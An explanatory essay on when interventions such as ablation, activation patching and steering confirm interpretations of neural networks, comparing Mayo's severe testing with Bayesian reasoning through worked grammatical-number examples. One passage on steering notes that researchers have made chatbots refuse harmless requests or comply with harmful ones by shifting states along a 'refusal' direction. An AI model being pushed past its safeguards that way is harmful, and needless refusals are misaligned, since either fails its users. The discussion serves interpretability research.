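# When does a successful intervention support an interpretation of a neural network? Severe tests and rival explanations

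## What does it mean to confirm an interpretation by intervening?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network computes its outputs. It produces interpretations, which are claims about what an internal part of a model represents or computes and how the model uses it. For example, researchers might claim that a certain part of a chatbot detects harmful requests and triggers refusals. To support such a claim, they commonly intervene by deliberately changing the part during a run and checking whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts. If it does, they usually treat the interpretation as at least partly confirmed. How strongly the result supports the interpretation depends on what else could have produced it, and judging that requires some knowledge of what is inside a model.

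### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. It turns each word of the input into a list of numbers (768 in BERT, an older and much-studied model), then uses arithmetic to revise these lists in a series of steps called layers. The numbers it computes for a given input are its activations, and the list for one word at one layer is the model's state there.

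Nearly all current language models are transformers, which build up their internal state as a running sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this sum. Leaving aside some rescaling, the state after a layer equals the state before it plus the outputs of the layer's attention heads and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. This accumulating state is called the residual stream, and every component reads from it and adds to it. Attention heads move information between words, so a state late in the sentence can include information from a noun near the beginning. An MLP block works on one word's state at a time. It multiplies the state by learned weights, passes the results through a threshold-like function and adds its output to the stream.

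A single number in these lists often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a vector in activation space. It gives each number in a state a fixed weight, and the weighted sum is the state's coordinate along that direction. If a direction encodes "plural", the coordinate should be high for plural sentences and low for singular ones.

SAE features are directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each state from a few entries in a list of thousands or millions of directions. People or other models label each feature based on the texts that activate it. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to a researcher, carries out a behaviour. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner describe a well-known circuit in which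 attention heads continue a repeated phrase. For example, after "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", they raise the probability of "sat".

### Decodable is not the same as used

In the second half of the 2010s, the usual evidence for an interpretation came from probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's states. If it can predict whether the subject is singular or plural from the state just before the verb, then grammatical number is decodable from that state. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) identifies the method's main limitation as the disconnect between the probe and the model. A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

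In Millière and Buckner's analogy, if someone threw block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Decodability can also mislead because a powerful probe may learn to compute the property itself from other information in the state. And Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that an earlier part of the model may drive both the state and the behaviour, in which case the two would be correlated although neither affects the other.

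*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) distinguished functional encodings, which a model uses, from spurious ones, which a probe can find but the model does not use. The researchers studied BERT, a 12-layer model that predicts masked-out words, on sentences where the subject's number determines whether the verb should be "goes" or "go". They trained a linear probe for number, deleted the direction it found from every state, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe succeeded. Before deletion, probes could read number from the subject noun almost perfectly at every layer, but deleting it there harmed verb agreement only up to layer 8. In the last layers, BERT's choice of verb no longer depended on the encoding at the noun. By then the number information had passed to the verb's position, where deleting it began to harm agreement.

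A probe alone could not have shown this. Lasri and colleagues point out that a model can use a property only if the property is extractable from its states, but that a property can be extractable without the model using it. Millière and Buckner make a similar point, drawing on philosophical theories of representation. They hold that a pattern of activation represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent the feature. Standard probes test only the first condition. For the second, Millière and Buckner turn to the interventionist account of causation, on which X directly causes Y if some change to X, with everything else held fixed, would change Y. Neuroscientists can seldom hold everything else fixed, but researchers can come much closer with a neural network because they can inspect and edit every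 number in it.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activations. The replacement values may be zeros, the component's average over many inputs, or its activations on some other input. The experimenter scores the model on the same set of inputs with and without the ablation. If the behaviour depends on the component, the score should fall. Barez and colleagues calculate a necessity score, which is one minus the ratio of the ablated model's score to the intact model's, and recommend removing random components of the same size for comparison. An experimenter can also overwrite everything except the component to test whether it is sufficient for the behaviour.

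Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, tested a single axis for grammatical number in six language models. The score was the probability that a model leans more towards a plural verb on a plural sentence than on a singular one, so chance is 0.5. Keeping only the axis left the score at 0.91 or higher, while removing only the axis lowered it to 0.25 or less.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. It uses two inputs, a base and a source, that differ in the respect under study. The experimenter alters the run on the base input by replacing some of its activations with those from the run on the source input. In Millière and Buckner's example, the base is "The capital of Germany is" and the source is "The capital of France is".

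1. Run the model on the source and store its activations.
2. Run it on the base and note the output, "Berlin".
3. Run it on the base again, but at one chosen place overwrite the activations with the stored ones, and let the rest of the computation proceed.

If the output changes to "Paris", the patched activations seem to carry what distinguishes the two sentences, and later layers seem to use it. A common score is the fraction of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes. It is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the patched run behaves like the source run. The experimenter may copy the entire state at the chosen place (whole-state patching) or only its coordinates along chosen directions (subspace patching). Subspace patching supports a narrower interpretation, about particular directions and not just a place in the network.

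In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of a direction v to the model's internal state h during a single run, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. The experimenter often finds the direction beforehand by averaging the states for one kind of text and subtracting the average for the opposite kind. Researchers have made chatbots refuse harmless requests, or comply with harmful ones, by moving their states along a "refusal" direction found in this way. If behaviour shifts, as predicted, towards the property named in the direction's label, researchers take this to confirm that the direction represents that property and influences the output. Barez and colleagues accept that the direction influences the output but warn that a steering vector may affect several features at once or work through unintended pathways.

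Joshi and colleagues are similarly cautious about interventions in general. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions, placing probes at the lowest level, association, and ablation and patching at the next, intervention. In their example, an edit that makes a model refuse supports the claim that intervening at that place changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism. Researchers still tend to publish the stronger kind of claim, because they want to know how the model works when nobody is editing it.

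### The flipped verb

Suppose a researcher claims that one direction at a middle layer carries the grammatical number of the sentence's subject, and that the model uses this direction to select between "is" and "are". The base input is "The key" and the source input is "The keys". The model predicts "is" as the next word for the base input and "are" for the source input.

The researcher takes the state at the last word before the verb and measures its coordinate along the direction. Suppose it is −2 for "The key" and 3 for "The keys". To intervene with a subspace patch, the researcher runs the model on "The key", pauses at the middle layer, and adds 5 units along the direction, which raises the coordinate to 3. Everything at right angles to the direction stays the same. When the run resumes, the model prefers "are", as the interpretation predicted.

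Experiments have produced such flips. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) found eight directions in BERT that separate singular from plural subjects, and pushed each state's coordinates along them to the opposite side. BERT chose the correct verb 91.7% of the time before the edit, and the wrong verb 84.6% of the time when the edit was applied to every word at layer 8. Schiffman's axis, which was strongest in late layers rather than middle ones, had a similar effect. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing it cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), which reviews such experiments, says they go "a long way towards establishing" that language models represent syntactic features, but calls the evidence preliminary.

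The researcher whose intervention flipped the verb still has to address rival explanations, which are other accounts of the model that would also predict the observed result. At least three fit the experiment as described.

Perhaps any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect, and the direction has nothing special to do with number. On this account, a push of 5 units leaves the state unlike those the later layers normally receive, so their output degrades and happens to favour "are". The example is weak evidence against this explanation because the patch ran only from plural to singular, so a damaged model that falls back on "are" would also pass. Hao and Linzen ran a stronger test, using both singular and plural subjects. They reasoned in advance that merely losing information would lower accuracy to about 50%, whereas writing in the opposite number would lower it to nearly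 zero. Their strongest result came from a large edit that multiplied each coordinate by minus four, whereas a mirror image would multiply it by minus one. In a control, they made the edit along random directions, and BERT's predictions for words other than nouns and verbs became about 53 times worse on a standard measure. Editing along the number directions left those predictions unharmed. This is good evidence that the number directions are selective, but it doesn't measure how often a random edit of the same strength would reverse a verb.

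The edit may also have switched on a dormant pathway, a route to the output that the model does not use in ordinary runs. The patched state combines a plural coordinate with everything else that belongs to "The key", a combination that perhaps no real sentence produces. Since MLP blocks contain threshold-like functions, a unit that is inactive on every ordinary sentence can cross its threshold in this state and push the output towards "are". The direction could then control the verb when edited without doing so in ordinary runs. Number might be perfectly decodable from it, much as it was from the noun in BERT's last layers, while the model computed the verb form by some other route.

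In the remaining rival explanation, the model does use the direction, but the direction might carry the number of the nearest noun rather than that of the subject. Patching between "The key" and "The keys" cannot distinguish the two accounts, however cleanly the verb flips, because the only noun is the subject. Linguists test agreement with sentences that can distinguish them, such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", one of Lasri and colleagues' examples, where a plural noun stands between a singular subject and its verb. Schiffman's prompt about the key and the cabinets also puts a plural noun after a singular subject. If the axis carried the number of the nearest noun, it would have been at "plural" because of "cabinets", and reversing it should have favoured "is". The probabilities moved the other way, so that one prompt counts against the nearest-noun account of Schiffman's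 axis.

Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that no available observation or experiment can separate an "equivalence class". The researcher's interpretation and its three rivals form such a class relative to this single patch, since each predicted "are". The researcher knows that this edit, at this layer, changed the verb after "The key". Whether the flip is also evidence that the model tracks the grammatical number of its subjects depends on how probable the flip would have been if that claim were false, which the result alone does not show.

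## When does passing a test count as evidence?

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a successful prediction supports a theory only if the prediction ran a real risk of failing. A theory that fits every outcome runs no such risk. Popper's examples of such theories were Freudian psychoanalysis and Marxist sociology, as van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) recount in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*. He thought a Marxist could explain both worker unrest and its absence equally well. Einstein's general theory of relativity, however, predicted how far the sun would bend light from distant stars, and astronomers at the 1919 eclipse could have measured a different amount.

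The psychologist Paul Meehl illustrated the point with two theories about the weather in Turin. One predicts rain on three days next month, and the other predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. In a 30-day month, 4,060 patterns of wet and dry days fit the first prediction and only one fits the second, so most people would be much more impressed if the second came true.

Meehl also criticized how psychologists tested their theories. They would predict that some effect exists, collect data and reject the null hypothesis of no effect. They judged the result by its p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. When the p-value was 0.001, they were tempted to treat the theory as supported to a degree of 0.999. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) quotes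 Meehl's judgment that such a test exposes the theory to only "a feeble risk". Many other theories would also predict some difference, and rejecting the null hypothesis rules out none of them. An interpretation of a neural network faces the same feeble risk if it predicts only that an intervention will change the output.

### The severity requirement

Popper never found a satisfactory way to measure how severe a test is, and he doubted that anyone could fully formalise severity. He also thought that surviving severe tests shows only how a theory has performed so far, not that the theory is reliable. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo disagreed with him on both points, most fully in her 2018 book *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*. She assesses a test by its error probabilities, meaning how often the procedure would lead to mistaken conclusions if researchers repeated it many times.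 Because these probabilities describe what a procedure can detect, she thinks a claim that survives a good procedure deserves some trust.

Mayo and Spanos set two conditions. A claim H passes a severe test with data x if

- x agrees with H, and
- the test would very probably have produced a result that agrees less well with H if H were false.

They compare this to a difficult exam. A student's high score fits the idea that she has mastered the material, and it is good evidence of mastery if a student who had not mastered most of the material would hardly ever score so high. The same score on an easy exam would fit that idea just as well but would be very weak evidence for it.

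*Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the principle. Under the weak form, a result does not support a claim if the test would probably have passed the claim even if it were false. Mayo calls such results "bad evidence, no test". The strong form adds that a pass is evidence when the test was highly capable of finding flaws in the claim and found few or none. A critic can apply the weak form by finding one realistic way in which the claim could be false and the test still pass. The strong form is much harder to satisfy, because a researcher who relies on it has to consider every way the claim could be false, or at least every way that matters for the conclusion.

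### Severity as a number

For simple statistical claims, Mayo and Spanos express the requirement as a formula. Suppose a researcher applies the subspace patch from the running example to 100 different singular prompts and records how much it raises the log-odds of "are" over "is" (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) for each prompt. Suppose also that the average rise is 0.30 and the standard deviation across prompts is 1.0. The standard error, which measures how far the average of such a sample typically lies from the true average, is then 1.0/√100, or 0.10.

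Write μ for the true average effect over all prompts of this kind. The researcher wants to claim that μ is greater than some value m. The severity with which that claim passes is

SEV(μ > m) = P(sample mean no larger than observed; μ = m).

This is the probability that 100 prompts would have given an average of 0.30 or less if the true effect were exactly m. The claim is also false if μ is below m, but then a low average would be even more probable. Calculating at m therefore gives the worst case, in which the claim could most easily have passed despite being false.

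If sample averages follow a normal distribution, the calculation for "μ is above 0.2" has three steps:

1. Subtract m from the observed average: 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10.
2. Divide by the standard error: 0.10/0.10 = 1.
3. Find the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 1, which is 0.84.

The claim "μ is above 0.1" has a severity of 0.98, because the observed average lies two standard errors above 0.1. Stronger claims about the effect's size have lower severity on the same data.

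| Claim about the average effect | Severity |
|---|---|
| above 0 | 0.999 |
| above 0.1 | 0.98 |
| above 0.2 | 0.84 |
| above 0.3 | 0.50 |
| above 0.4 | 0.16 |

The researcher observed an average of 0.30, but this is poor evidence that the true effect exceeds 0.3. If the true effect were exactly 0.3, half of all samples would average more than hers. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) recommends that researchers always report at least one claim their result does not support, and suggests using the claim that the true effect exceeds the observed average as a benchmark.

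The table also shows why we learn little about an intervention from statistical significance alone. Mayo and Spanos point out that a result at a given significance level indicates a smaller effect when it comes from a larger sample. This matters in interpretability, where researchers can easily generate more prompts. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error in the example would be 0.01, and an average rise of 0.03 would lie three standard errors above zero, just as 0.30 does with 100 prompts. Both results give "above 0" a severity of 0.999, but the larger experiment gives practically no support to "above 0.1".

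A reversed version of the formula applies to interventions that seem to do nothing. The severity of "μ is no greater than m" is the probability of a larger average than the observed one if μ were equal to m. If an ablation had an observed average effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.10, the claim that its true effect is no greater than 0.3 would have a severity of 0.99, but "no greater than 0.1" would have a severity of only 0.69. Mayo and Spanos give the example of a "Ms Rosy", who takes an insignificant result as proof that any effect is tiny. Her claim has a severity of only 0.16, because the test would probably have missed an effect slightly larger than she allows.

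All these numbers depend on statistical assumptions, and Mayo calls them only an "indication" of severity until the researcher has checked those assumptions. A hundred prompts that differ only in the noun may give almost the same result, and would then provide less evidence than a hundred independent prompts. In that case, the true standard error would be larger than 0.10, and the claims that the effect is above 0, 0.1 or 0.2 would have lower severities than the table shows.

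### An effect is not a mechanism

If the assumptions hold, the severity of 0.84 applies only to the statistical claim that this patch raises the log-odds of "are" by more than 0.2 on average. The calculation does not test the mechanistic claim that the direction carries the subject's number and that the model uses it to choose the verb. The 100 prompts could still have averaged 0.30, with the same severity for the statistical claim, if any disturbance of the same size favoured "are", if the patch switched on a dormant pathway, or if the direction carried the number of the nearest noun.

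Mayo lists four kinds of mistake that researchers should probe for: taking noise for a real effect, overestimating the effect's size, relying on false statistical assumptions, and wrongly linking the measurement to a substantive claim. Testing more prompts protects against noise and helps estimate the effect's size, but it doesn't help link the effect to a mechanism. In an example from Mayo and Spanos, a test shows that the average concentration of lead in people's blood exceeds a reference value, but not where the lead came from.

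Physicists faced a similar gap when they interpreted the eclipse observations. In Mayo's reconstruction, they first asked a statistical question, whether the deflection of starlight exceeded the Newtonian prediction, which was half of Einstein's. It did, but they still had to ask whether the sun's gravity was responsible. Defenders of Newton proposed other explanations, many of which fitted the data better than general relativity did. Physicists tested and rejected these one by one, and much of the eclipse result's strength as evidence for Einstein came from those tests. Even then, according to Mayo, nobody had a stringent estimate of the deflection until radio astronomers measured signals from quasars in the 1960s.

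### Severity against a named rival

In the formula, "the claim is false" means exactly that μ is m or lower, but nobody has listed all the ways a claim about a network's mechanism could be false. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) raises this as a serious difficulty for Mayo's definition in general, because she gives no general method for calculating the probability of the data if H is false.

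A researcher can avoid part of the difficulty by naming a rival R and calculating

severity against R = P(test fails; R is true) = 1 − P(test passes; R is true).

This quantity is narrower than Mayo's severity, which has to cover every alternative within the statistical model, but it is enough to apply the weak principle. A named rival is one way for the claim to be false, so if the test would usually pass under that rival, the pass is poor evidence for the claim. High severity against every named rival is less conclusive, because it doesn't cover rivals nobody has thought of.

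The researcher also can't admit just any rival. Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard's remark that one can always propose that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". No test result could count against that proposal, so every test would have zero severity against it. Rivals therefore need support beyond their fit to the result. The three in the running example have such support because large edits can damage a model's output, networks contain units that respond only above a threshold, and nearby nouns can differ in number from the subject.

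Suppose the researcher estimates, under each account, the probability that the patch would flip the model's preferred verb to "are". The probabilities in this table are invented to show the reasoning.

| Account | Probability of passing if true | Severity against it |
|---|---|---|
| The direction carries the subject's number and the model uses it (the claim) | 0.95 | |
| Any disturbance of this size would favour "are" | 0.80 | 0.20 |
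| The patch switches on a dormant pathway | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The direction carries the nearest noun's number | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The flip fits the claim very well, which is why it looks convincing, but this satisfies only the first of Mayo and Spanos's conditions. If the direction had nothing special to do with number, the test would have exposed this only one time in five. It would have exposed either of the other rivals, if true, only one time in ten. Under the weak principle, the flip is therefore not good evidence for the claim.

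These low severity figures are properties of the test and would change with a different one. For instance, an intervention on "The key next to the cabinets" could have much higher severity against the nearest-noun account, but might have no higher severity against the dormant pathway.

The same model given the same prompt and the same edit computes the same result every time, so the probabilities have to range over something that could have been different, such as the prompt, the direction or the trained model. For the disturbance account, 0.80 might mean that four in five random directions of the same strength would also produce "are". A researcher can estimate that figure by experiment. The 0.90 for dormant pathways is harder to estimate, because she would need to know how often such pathways exist and respond to edits of this kind.

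### The Bayesian alternative

Many philosophers and statisticians would analyse the verb flip without using severity. Bayesians represent uncertainty by assigning probabilities to hypotheses and updating them as data come in. To compare a claim H with a rival R after seeing data x, they use

P(H | x) / P(R | x) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(x | H) / P(x | R)].

The ratio on the left is the posterior odds. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which express how plausible H was relative to R before the data were seen. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better H predicted the data than R did. Statisticians usually call it the Bayes factor when they use it to compare two hypotheses.

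With the invented numbers, the likelihood ratio for the claim over the disturbance account is 0.95/0.80, or 1.19. Over each of the other two rivals, it is 0.95/0.90, or 1.06. On the conventional scale that van Dongen and colleagues reproduce, a ratio between 1 and 3 is "anecdotal" evidence. If the researcher first gave each of the four accounts a probability of 25%, the flip would raise the claim to 27%. If she first gave the claim 70% and each rival 10%, the flip would raise the claim to 72%.

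So far a Bayesian and a severe tester would judge the experiment in much the same way, because the likelihood ratio depends on severity. For a single test that can only pass or fail, the likelihood ratio after a pass is P(test passes; H) divided by one minus the severity against R. If the severity against the disturbance account rose from 0.20 to 0.95, the ratio would rise from 1.19 to 19. As long as the claim itself predicts a pass, severe tests are the ones that give high likelihood ratios.

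A hypothesis can pass a severe test and still be improbable, because its posterior probability depends on the prior and severity does not. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 directions, of which 10 carry grammatical number, and a test that passes 95% of those 10 and 5% of the others. She picks one direction at random and it passes. The severity of the test is 0.95, because 95% of directions that don't carry number would have failed. But if she tested all 1,000, she could expect 9.5 directions that carry number and 49.5 that don't to pass, so only about 16% of the passing directions would carry number. This is the base-rate objection. Mayo and Spanos attribute the broader objection, that severity can conflict with posterior probabilities, to the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Achinstein.

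They reply that severity is meant to measure how well a test procedure has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. They think a rule that makes the claim's standing depend on the base rate is a different criterion, and a less useful one for finding errors. Mayo also declines to assign prior probabilities to hypotheses, except in special cases where the quantity varies with a known frequency.

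The reply shows that 0.95 and 16% measure different things, but the 16% still matters. A direction drawn at random from a batch with a known composition seems to be one of the special cases Mayo allows, and anyone deciding whether to build a monitoring tool on that direction would want to know that it is probably not genuine. Researchers seldom know what fraction of directions carry a given property, so they can rarely do this calculation with real figures. Even so, a severity of 0.95 doesn't mean that an interpretation has a 95% chance of being true.

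### Can Bayesians have severity too?

Van Dongen and colleagues accept that severity matters, but they treat it as a property of an experiment's design. They grant that once the data are in, the Bayes factor is the same however severe the test was. A Bayesian can still prefer experiments that will probably yield strong evidence and probably won't mislead, and the best way to design such experiments is to test specific hypotheses that make contrasting predictions.

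They give an invented trial of two treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder. A vague hypothesis puts the success rate of treatment A anywhere below 50% and that of treatment B anywhere above it. A specific hypothesis puts A between 20% and 30% and B between 70% and 80%. They compare each hypothesis with a model in which all pairs of rates are equally likely, using data where exactly a quarter of the patients on A and three quarters of those on B recover. With 20 patients per treatment, the Bayes factor is 16.5 for the specific hypothesis and 3.9 for the vague one. With only four patients per treatment, the Bayes factor for the specific hypothesis is 4.4, still higher than the vague hypothesis reaches with 20. The vague hypothesis allows a quarter of all possible pairs of rates, so its Bayes factor cannot exceed 4, however much data there is. The specific one allows 1%, so its limit is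 100.

This is Meehl's point about rainy days in numerical form. It suggests that the researcher whose edit flipped the verb should predict more than a change of output. Hao and Linzen did so when they worked out in advance how far BERT's accuracy should fall under each explanation. Predicting how the log-odds should rise with each increase in the edit's strength would be riskier still.

Van Dongen and colleagues also want researchers to calculate in advance how often an experiment would mislead them. One of their examples compares two groups of 36 people. They would not call this a severe test because, if there were a real, moderate effect, the comparison would produce misleading evidence against it 9.6% of the time and inconclusive evidence 55.1% of the time.

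Van Dongen and colleagues' criticism of Mayo's formula is less persuasive. In her example, a water plant's cooling system normally discharges water at about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and a temperature above 153 is a full emergency. An average reading of 152, with a standard error of 1, gives a severity of only 0.16 to the claim that the true temperature is above 153. Van Dongen and colleagues object that the severity would be the same if the normal temperature were 100, when a reading of 152 would be alarming. Mayo answers that a reading 50 standard errors above normal would make her suspect the thermometer, and that choosing an absurdly low figure for comparison makes it no safer to infer a temperature above 153 from a reading of 152. Her opponents are right that officials should act quickly in such a case, but Mayo treats the decision to act as separate from what the data show. Similarly,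 in interpretability, an effect of 0.30 looks overwhelming next to the hypothesis that the edit does nothing, but that contrast adds nothing to the evidence that the effect exceeds 0.4.

### Where the two accounts advise differently

Suppose the researcher tries her patch at each of 20 layers and reports the one layer where it worked. If no layer carried number and each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance of at least one pass would be 64%. A severe tester would evaluate the whole search, which in that case would have a 36% chance of finding nothing, compared with 95% for a single planned test. The Bayes factor for the reported layer compares only the probability of that layer's pass under two hypotheses, so it stays at 0.95/0.05, or 19.

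A Bayesian could allow for the search by giving each layer a low prior probability. Mayo objects that the search makes the test less able to reveal an error, without making the hypothesis about that layer any less believable. She raises the same complaint about optional stopping, in which a researcher keeps adding data until the result looks significant. Anyone who does this for long enough is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually, and a Bayes factor doesn't show that it happened. Someone who relied on the reported Bayes factor alone would therefore have no reason to ask an interpretability researcher how many layers, directions, prompts and edit strengths she tried. A severe tester would ask, and would discount a result reported without the answer.

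They also treat missing rivals differently. If the researcher compared her claim only with the hypothesis that the direction has no effect, and that hypothesis gave the flip a probability of 0.05, the Bayes factor would again be 19. That counts as strong evidence on the conventional scale, even though the other rivals were left out. Mayo calls this mistake "non-exhaustive contrastivism". For example, one white swan gives an infinite Bayes factor for the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white over the hypothesis that all are black, but it hardly shows that the figure is 90% rather than 30%. She is criticizing tests that use Bayes factors, not Bayesian inference in general. A Bayesian who included all four accounts of the verb flip would reach the 27% calculated earlier and would not be misled.

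Finally, a Bayesian may accept a claim largely because it was already plausible. The researcher who started at 70% and ended at 72% can reasonably keep believing that her direction carries number. A severe tester would not object to her believing this, only to her publishing the flip as confirmation.

Severity seems the better standard for judging a published intervention experiment, because readers need to know whether the procedure could have exposed a mistake, and they may not share the researcher's priors. The Bayesian account is more useful for deciding which rival explanations to test and what to believe afterwards. Mayo herself suggests a compromise in which researchers who report a Bayes factor also say, qualitatively if necessary, how severe a test the claim has passed.

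### How the idea reached interpretability

Neural network researchers were asking for stricter tests before they adopted Mayo's vocabulary. Leavitt and Morcos argued in 2020 that interpretability needed falsifiable hypotheses. In 2023 Bowers and colleagues applied severe testing to the use of deep networks as models of human cognition, where a network may match people's behaviour without working the way people do. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) cites both papers and applies severe testing to claims about mechanisms inside models.

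Vilas and colleagues observe that the same behaviour can come from different capacities. A network that separates pictures of animals from pictures of objects may have formed an abstract representation of animals, or it may rely on backgrounds that appeared with animals in its training data. They find a similar problem in studies of internal parts, where many researchers treat a mechanism as explained once they have located a component that affects the behaviour, without saying what operation it performs. In one case they cite, researchers had located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but intervening on those layers did not edit the facts as expected.

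Vilas and colleagues propose that researchers ask how likely a method is to reveal that a hypothesised mechanism is absent. This is Mayo's second condition applied to a mechanism. Their example is how a model recalls that Paris is the capital of France. The hypothesis is that middle MLP layers work as a memory of paired vectors, in which a "key" vector responds to the subject, France, and its partner, the "value", promotes words associated with France. If this is right, researchers should find particular vectors in particular weight matrices. Vilas and colleagues add that the predictions should at least differ from those for an untrained model, and that researchers should check whether the same predictions would follow from another plausible mechanism. They also recommend trying the method on systems whose design is already known, to see whether it can reject a false hypothesis. They don't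 measure how severe existing methods are.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives a recent example of such a measurement with a specific rival. The paper presents a statistical test for whether an algorithm may be predicting something other than what its designers intended. An admissions algorithm, for example, might predict an applicant's race or gender better than it predicts success on the course. This resembles the worry that a direction carries the nearest noun's number and not the subject's, although Coston examines only the algorithm's predictions, not its internals. She calibrates the predictions for the intended outcome and for the forbidden one, then compares the algorithm's errors on each. The algorithm passes only if it is clearly better at predicting the intended outcome, and she sets the threshold so that a flawed algorithm will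 rarely pass. A failure is inconclusive because sound algorithms can also fail. In her admissions example, the algorithm passed the test for gender but not the one for race.

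## What else could explain a behaviour that disappears when a component is removed?

Suppose a researcher claims that one attention head detects whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. She sets the head's output to zero, and the model's rate of picking the right verb falls from 95% to 50%. Her interpretation predicted this drop, but so do several other accounts of the head. Some of them depend on the value she chose, because after any ablation later layers still read something in place of the head's output.

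### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

All three common kinds of ablation leave the computation before the component unchanged and recompute everything after it. They differ in how much of the component's own output they keep.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero, which removes even its average output. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) objected that zero is an arbitrary value, since later components may rely on the average output as a constant, and they found that zeroing gave noisy results. They studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In this task, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

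Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes whatever varies, so the choice of set determines what information the model loses. In Wang and colleagues' test sentences, one name always occurs twice. Averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats, which the model needs for the task. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template to keep the grammar intact.

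Resampling ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another input. Each replacement is a value the component actually produces, so its size and range are normal. But it carries information from the other input, which may push the model towards a wrong answer, whereas an average would only remove information. The effect also varies a lot between replacements, so researchers average the results over several.

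### How zeroing can do damage

A component might write a number x between 9 and 11, depending on how formal the sentence is, and have no information about the subject. A later unit receives the input s + x − 10. The signal s comes from elsewhere in the model and equals 4 for plural subjects and −4 for singular ones. The −10 is a constant from training that cancels the component's usual output. The unit outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise outputs the input unchanged. The model produces "are" when the unit's output is above 1 and "is" otherwise.

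| What the later unit reads as x | Input, plural subject | Input, singular subject | Verbs chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary value, 9 to 11 | 3 to 5 | −5 to −3 | "are", "is" |
| mean, 10 | 4 | −4 | "are", "is" |
| resampled value, 9 to 11 | 3 to 5 | −5 to −3 | "are", "is" |
| zero | −6 | −14 | "is", "is" |

In ordinary runs, the unit's input never falls below −5. Zeroing the component lowers this input to −6 or −14, so the unit outputs zero for every sentence and accuracy drops to 50% on a balanced set. The model has lost only a constant, and all the information about number is still in s, but the result matches the researcher's prediction.

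Zeroing can mislead in another way when the component does carry number. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a formula for locating any replacement value relative to ordinary ones. Take a prompt and a partner prompt with the opposite answer. Let m be the midpoint between the component's two activations, and Δ the partner's activation minus the prompt's own. A replacement v then has the strength

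λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Strength is 1 for the prompt's own value, −1 for its partner's value, and 0 for the midpoint, which favours neither answer. If a head writes 9 for singular subjects and 11 for plural ones, replacing its output with 10 gives a strength of 0. Replacing it with zero gives a strength of 10 on singular prompts and −10 on plural ones, so both get a "singular" signal at ten times its normal strength. Accuracy would again fall to 50%, this time because the model would choose the wrong verb for every plural sentence.

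The formula also shows that mean ablation is neutral only on average. For a pair of prompts with activations of 10.4 and 10.6, the same replacement value of 10 has a strength of 5 in one direction or the other. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the experimenter doesn't choose this strength in any of the three methods.

### What a loss leaves open

General damage is therefore a serious rival explanation whenever the replacement is a value that never occurs in the model's normal operation. The easiest control is to repeat the ablation with a mean or resampled value and see whether the behaviour still disappears. The researcher can also test the ablated model on unrelated tasks, such as closing brackets or recalling capitals, where performance should also fall if later layers are malfunctioning. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the term "downstream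 breakage" for later components performing worse because of an ablation. They look for it where the ablation reduces the output by more than the component's direct contribution. This excess is ambiguous, though, because removing a component that supplies later ones with useful information would also produce it.

A component may also matter for all fluent text. When Wang and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's MLP layers one at a time, the model still identified indirect objects well unless they removed the first. That drop alone doesn't show that the first layer is specific to indirect objects, because every later layer can use its output and removing it might harm any other task as much. To check for such a general effect, the researcher would measure how much the ablation lowers the probability of the correct next word in ordinary text. She would then compare her component with others of the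 same type, in the same or neighbouring layers, that do equal harm to ordinary text when removed. If removing those harms verb agreement just as much, the drop in agreement gives her no reason to connect her head with grammatical number.

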